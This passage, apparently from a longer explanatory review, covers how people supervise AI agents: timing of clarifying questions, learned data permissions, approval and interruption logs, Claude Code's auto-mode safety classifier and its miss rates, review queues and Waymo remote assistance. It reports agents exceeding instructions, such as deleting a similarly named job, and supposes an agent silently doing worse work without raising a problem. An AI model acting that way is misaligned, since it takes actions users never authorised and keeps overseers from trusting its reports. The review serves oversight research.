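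The test is harder than ordinary work in one respect. The operator answers only specific questions, so an agent can't simply ask whether there is anything else it should know. A real supervisor might answer that, though probably not completely.

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. Of their replies to wrong plans, 43% left out the fact that would have corrected the plan. An unadjusted simulated operator left it out only 7% of the time, so the researchers built one that answered more like people and used it for the results in the table. Reviewers in real work may also leave out such facts, and an agent that relies on having its plans rejected may learn only that something is wrong.

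### Asking too late

A good question can also come too late to be useful. Gulati and colleagues measured this by removing one piece of information from a task and supplying it after a fixed share of the actions the task normally takes. The missing information was the goal in some tasks and which data to use in others. The agents couldn't ask for it. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

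| When the information arrived | Tool tasks: goal | Tool tasks: data | Code repair: goal | Code repair: data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% of the actions | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

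In the tool tasks, which took only 6 to 20 actions, learning the goal after 10% of the work was almost as good as knowing it from the start. By 70%, learning the goal no longer helped. Information about data lost its value more gradually, perhaps because agents could find some of it by exploring.

According to the paper's abstract, any clarification past the midpoint leads to worse results than never asking. The code-repair results contradict this, since even an answer that came after 90% of the work was better than none. Revising code may be easier for an agent than undoing a series of actions in other programs. Each column is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

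In the office tasks where the models could ask questions on their own initiative, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked halfway through. That is late if the goal is unclear. Asking about the goal at the start also suits the supervisor, who has just written the request and still has it in mind.

### Learning one user's permissions

An agent can learn from approval prompts, because every click shows what its supervisor allows. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested this by asking 205 people to train an imaginary assistant. The participants decided what personal data it could share in situations involving health, finance, entertainment and other matters. For instance, a flight-booking tool may request a passport number that it doesn't need for a domestic flight.

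The researchers then built a system to predict each person's decisions. It gives a language model the person's earlier decisions as examples, then combines its prediction with the choices of people who had decided similarly. The system was right 85.1% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.9% without any of the person's earlier decisions, and decisions from one to four earlier tasks improved that by 10.8%.

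If the system decided all of 100 requests itself, it would avoid 100 questions to the user and make about 15 mistakes. If it decides only when it is confident and asks the user otherwise, its accuracy rises to 94.4%. Wu and colleagues associate this stricter setting with 74.1% of the data, but they don't make clear whether the system decided those requests or left them to the user. If it decided them, it would avoid 74 questions and make about four mistakes. If it left them to the user, it would avoid 26 questions and make one or two mistakes.

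Whether four mistakes are acceptable depends on what they are. The user can type in a birth date that the assistant wrongly withheld, but nobody can take back a passport number that it wrongly shared. An assistant should therefore require more confidence to share sensitive data than to withhold it.

The people in the study also struggled to set suitable permissions, often allowing too much or too little. A system that predicted their decisions perfectly would repeat those mistakes.

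New kinds of request are also difficult because a user's decision in one case may not predict their decision in the next. The language model can still make a prediction about a type of data it has never seen, without new training. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes Janus, an assistant that turns a single decision into a broader rule. Tests with simulated users showed that such a rule may not fit later cases. For example, someone who lets an airline have their birth date may not want a hotel's marketing department to have it.

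Predicting a user's decisions from past ones also relies on their preferences staying the same, as they largely did in Wu and colleagues' study. If a user has allowed an assistant to share their location 20 times and then changes their mind, a confident assistant won't ask. Even if it asked about a random 5% of the decisions it was confident about, it would share the location about 19 more times on average before asking. For sensitive data, users need a simple way to withdraw permission without waiting to be asked.

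### When an agent doesn't raise a problem

All these methods assume that an agent will tell its supervisor when it recognizes a problem. But an agent might object to a task, or notice a flaw in it, and do worse work without saying so.

Better uncertainty estimates wouldn't help with such an agent, because it wouldn't report its doubts. As with an overconfident agent, the supervisor could discover the problem only by checking work the agent hadn't asked about.

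## Records of how people supervise deployed agents

Companies that sell agents can see in their logs how often users approve the agents' actions, interrupt them and answer their questions. These logs record real work and cover far more people than any experiment. But users choose how closely to supervise depending on the work, so sessions with more supervision may differ from those with less for reasons other than the supervision.

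### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from other companies' software built on Claude models. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of most actions unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

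Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and the median turn took about 45 seconds. Anthropic thinks people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but the logs are also consistent with other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. They may also have trusted the agent more from the start, since they are unusually heavy users. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. The study also didn't measure what share of errors users caught, so it can't show whether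 people who interrupt 9% of turns stop more errors than people who approve every action.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The theories of learning predict roughly this combination of less help and better results. But the models, the product and the staff's skill at giving instructions could all have improved in those months. The decline may be due more to supervisors learning about the agent than the reverse.

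In software built by other companies, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when there was none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may be checking complex tasks less even though more can go wrong in them.

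Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, the imaginary developer with 200 actions a day would get one or two prompts a day under a rule that required approval only for irreversible actions. The rule would still miss errors whose consequences are harder to undo than the action itself, like the faulty login check in Lovable's apps.

### Why agents stop and why people stop them

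Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. This suggests that the agent can detect, to some extent, when a task is too difficult for it.

The study also compared how often Claude asked questions with how often people interrupted it on tasks of the same complexity. Cosmic, a company that sells content-management software, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked a question in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, so Claude started most of the stops. Neither comparison shows that Claude asked the right questions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks.

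Claude also sorted 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping. The most common reasons were as follows.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical background it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
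| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

An agent that learned its user's preferences could avoid many of the questions about how to approach a task or interpret a vague request, which make up almost half of its stops. It would still need passwords and someone to run tests it couldn't run itself, so even perfect knowledge of a supervisor's wishes wouldn't reduce the query rate to zero.

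The interruptions are a poor measure of errors. In about a third, the supervisor supplied something the agent lacked or had got wrong, and these come closest to cases where the agent was about to make an error and failed to ask. But 17% were partly complaints about speed, so a faster agent would be interrupted less even if it made just as many mistakes.

### Prompts approved and plans rejected

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented. Anthropic took the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

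The approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers are paying attention. If 3% of the actions are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them. The imaginary developer whose agent makes ten errors in 200 actions a day should approve 95% of them, and 99% once the agent makes only two errors. A careless reviewer might have the same approval rate but reject correct actions and approve the errors. The rise from the 93% that Anthropic gave in an earlier article could therefore mean that the agent improved or that people stopped checking. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of inattention because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

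The 97% describes only the prompts that people still saw, and users had also turned many prompts off. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

People may reject plans more often than single actions because a plan contains more decisions to object to, even if they read both equally carefully. If a plan contains 16 separate decisions and the user objects to each with a probability of 3%, as with single actions, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or 39%. People may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want.

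A plan is a good place for a checkpoint because users are 13 times as likely to reject a plan as an action prompt. At 15 seconds each, 13 prompts take over three minutes and interrupt the user 13 times. The user could spend that time reviewing one plan in one sitting. The agent also hasn't yet done any work that a rejection would waste. The user still needs a second checkpoint before irreversible actions.

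### How automated approval works

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier. According to Anthropic, auto mode allows file reads, file searches and actions that the user has permitted by a narrow rule without running the classifier. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because version control can reverse them. The classifier checks the rest, such as shell commands, web access and changes to files outside that folder.

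The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It checks what the action would actually do and whether the user authorized it. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The classifier is supposed to block this, because the user never named that job and it might have belonged to somebody else.

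The check first runs a quick filter that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower stage that reasons about whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

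For a developer with 200 harmless actions a day, the second stage reduces false alarms from 17 a day to fewer than one, but more of the dangerous actions get through. The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for such cases could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user goes back to deciding which actions to allow. If there is no user to ask, the program ends the session instead.

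This makes each interruption more informative, because the user is no longer interrupted for every action in some category. But the classifier checks for danger, and most mistakes about what a user wants aren't dangerous in that sense. An agent that writes code letting customers combine a coupon with a loyalty discount is only editing a project file, so the classifier never evaluates the decision. The developer still has to rely on the agent's questions or read the code.

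### A new default

Anthropic first offered auto mode as an option, then made it the default on August 14, 2026, for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, except for users who had already chosen another default. Business customers on the Enterprise plan or using the models through cloud services still had to switch it on, but Anthropic planned to change their default within about a month. On October 22, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team users the following week.

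Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This is an improvement only if people didn't need the interruptions, which the figure can't show.

Some users have found that certain actions need a person's approval even when they pose no danger to a computer. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own coding, often in three or four sessions at once. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he switches out of auto mode and checks each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare company, set auto mode not to approve emails and chat messages to other people.

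The new default also makes the February study outdated. In early 2026, most new users began by approving individual actions and stopped as they gained experience. A user who starts in auto mode may skip that period and so have less opportunity to learn what the agent tends to get wrong.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how much harm occurred under manual and automated approval. In May and June 2026, it took sessions flagged for review by its safety systems, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A grade of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

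Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of grade 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

The announcement doesn't say what share of sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode, so these percentages don't measure the risk of harm in an ordinary session. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. About six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions would then be harmful. Auto mode has the higher rate of harm if the systems flag its sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. They might, because an agent that works for longer does more that could attract attention. They might also flag auto mode sessions less often, in which case auto mode's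 advantage would be larger than it looks.

The comparison may also be skewed because auto mode wasn't yet the default, so its users had chosen it. The Gusto engineer who verifies every call on production systems by hand leaves auto mode for work in which severe harm is possible. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more severe harm even if manual approval works just as well. A fair test would assign the mode at random for similar work. Until someone runs one, the comparison shows that manual approval often fails to prevent serious harm, but not how much harm auto mode prevents.

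### Several agents competing for one person

The models in which agents share a supervisor matter only if people run several agents at once. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, measured this for Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. They recorded the most agents each user had working at the same time during a week in June 2026, counting agents as simultaneous if their work overlapped for more than 30 seconds.

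About 64% of individual users and 67% of users in organizations never ran two agents at once, and most of the others never ran more than two. Among OpenAI's workers, only 10.7% ran just one at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once. These figures are weekly peaks, so someone who ran five agents for one minute counts the same as someone who ran five all week.

The median OpenAI employee had agents working for 2.5 hours on June 11. At the 99th percentile, agents worked about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three running around the clock. Fitting that work into an eight-hour day would take about nine agents at once, more than the six that one person could run in the earlier fan-out example. Some of the work presumably continued overnight, with nobody there to answer questions. Johnston and colleagues point out that OpenAI is an unusually favorable setting, with expert users and no limits on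 use, so its figures may show where other companies are heading rather than their current use.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents that Anthropic employees had started and directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even in non-technical jobs, reading everything the agents wrote would have taken half the work week, so people who also had other work to do could not review it all.

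One engineer told the researchers of "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, relays another engineer's comparison of the work to babysitting, where a child who wants a juice box opened sounds as upset as one with a cut finger. If every request looks equally urgent, the supervisor has to open each one to find out which matters. Wang and colleagues' scheduling policy avoids this by weighing the harm of delaying each task, but it needs an estimate of that harm, which the second engineer's agents evidently didn't supply.

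Employees responded with what the study calls meta-work, such as building tools that show what their agents are doing and monitoring chains of automated tasks. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, meta-work grew from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. So people are handling the many requests partly by using more agents for supervision.

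The study's most quoted figure is that Claude spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* describes this as waiting for new instructions, which would include times when agents had finished their work and had no question to ask. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether idle agents matter to the business. An idle agent does little harm, whereas a person who hurries to keep it busy may answer badly.

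### Queues for code review

Finished code can also queue for human review. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague can review before it becomes part of the project. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports GitHub's count of more than 17 million pull requests a month from agents in June 2026. It also cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software for analyzing developers' work. Faros compared each customer's periods of lowest and highest AI use, covering 22,000 developers in all. When AI use was highest, median time in review was 441.5% higher and 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review.

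*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes an earlier Faros study of more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests. Their average pull request was 154% larger, and review took 91% longer.

A fivefold increase in waiting doesn't require a fivefold increase in work. If changes arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to review, the standard formula for a single queue gives the average time from submission to the end of review as

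1 / (reviews the team can do per day − changes that arrive per day).

If a team can review ten changes a day and receives five, each change takes a fifth of a day on average, including the wait. If the team receives nine, each takes a whole day, so an 80% increase in work increases the delay by 400%. Questions from several agents are delayed in the same way when their supervisor is almost always busy.

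In public projects, by contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests had a shorter median time to merge than people's in every month it studied. Agents' pull requests were also more likely to get no review, although their unreviewed share fell steadily while people's stayed about the same. The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict, because a change that nobody reviews can be merged quickly, and time to merge leaves out changes that projects rejected or left waiting. Public projects may also work differently from Faros's customers, which are companies. None of these studies assigned AI use at random, so other things that changed in the same teams may explain part of the delay.

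Some of the delay comes from the size of the changes. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents. Pull requests from Claude Code were about eight times as large as the median for the other groups and waited longer for a first review. The agents also differed widely in how often projects later reversed their changes. A team could therefore save review time by asking for smaller changes and by checking some agents' work less closely than others'.

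Having AI do part of the review doesn't reliably reduce delays. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that some forms of AI participation were associated with shorter delays in projects that had adopted AI gradually or had moved quickly to agents. In projects that had quickly adopted language models, AI participation was associated with longer delays.

Some projects have stopped trying to keep up with pull requests. Ladybird, a web browser project, now accepts changes only from its own maintainers. Zed, which makes a code editor, has built a tool that lets developers review changes inside their conversations with agents, without opening a pull request. These reviews don't appear in public records, so future studies based on those records may underestimate how much review takes place.

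### Driverless cars that call for help

Developers of driverless cars faced the same choice earlier, with more serious consequences. During testing, a safety driver sits behind the wheel, watches everything the car does and takes over if necessary. This is equivalent to reviewing every output, with only seconds to react. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been distracted by a phone throughout the trip.

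Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, removed the safety driver after long testing. Its cars instead send questions to remote staff, for example when the software can't find a way past a blocked lane. The staff see the car's camera feeds and give advice but don't steer, and the software can reject the advice.

In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, whereas a safety driver supervises one. If all the cars were on the road and the assistants were never idle, each car would average at most 84 seconds of attention an hour. The ratio doesn't measure how often the cars request help, or how often they should have requested it and didn't.

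An average is also a poor guide to how many assistants a company needs on a bad day. In December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation first. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delays added to the congestion. Queueing models usually assume that requests arrive independently, but in this case one event caused many cars to send the same request at once.

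Waymo had introduced these confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and said it would adjust them. It also planned to tell the whole fleet about power failures so each car wouldn't have to ask. A company running many copies of a coding agent could likewise answer a common question once and send the answer to every copy.

The comparison with a developer is imperfect. Remote assistants have no other work for a question to interrupt. But a coding agent can usually wait without harming anyone, while a car that stops to ask may block a street.

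### Where the law requires a person

For some uses, the law limits how far a company can reduce human checking. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with more oversight where the risk is greater. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system.

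The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each output, so a system that asks when in doubt could comply if its overseers can also step in unasked. But when a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. The visual search experiments suggest that the second person may add less protection than intended.

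The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Most coding agents fall outside these categories.

The EU's data protection law generally bars companies from making decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person by automated means alone. It allows exceptions, such as decisions necessary for a contract, but the person affected can then usually demand that a human review the case. That person may notice errors that the system and its supervisor would miss.

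Anthropic argues against laws requiring people to approve every action, because such laws would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company has an interest in lighter rules, but the evidence on approval prompts supports this argument. A person who clicks "allow" 200 times a day would comply with a law that requires only approval. Article 14 instead requires that the overseer be able to notice a problem and intervene, which is harder for a regulator to verify. Sentinel items would be one way to test this ability.
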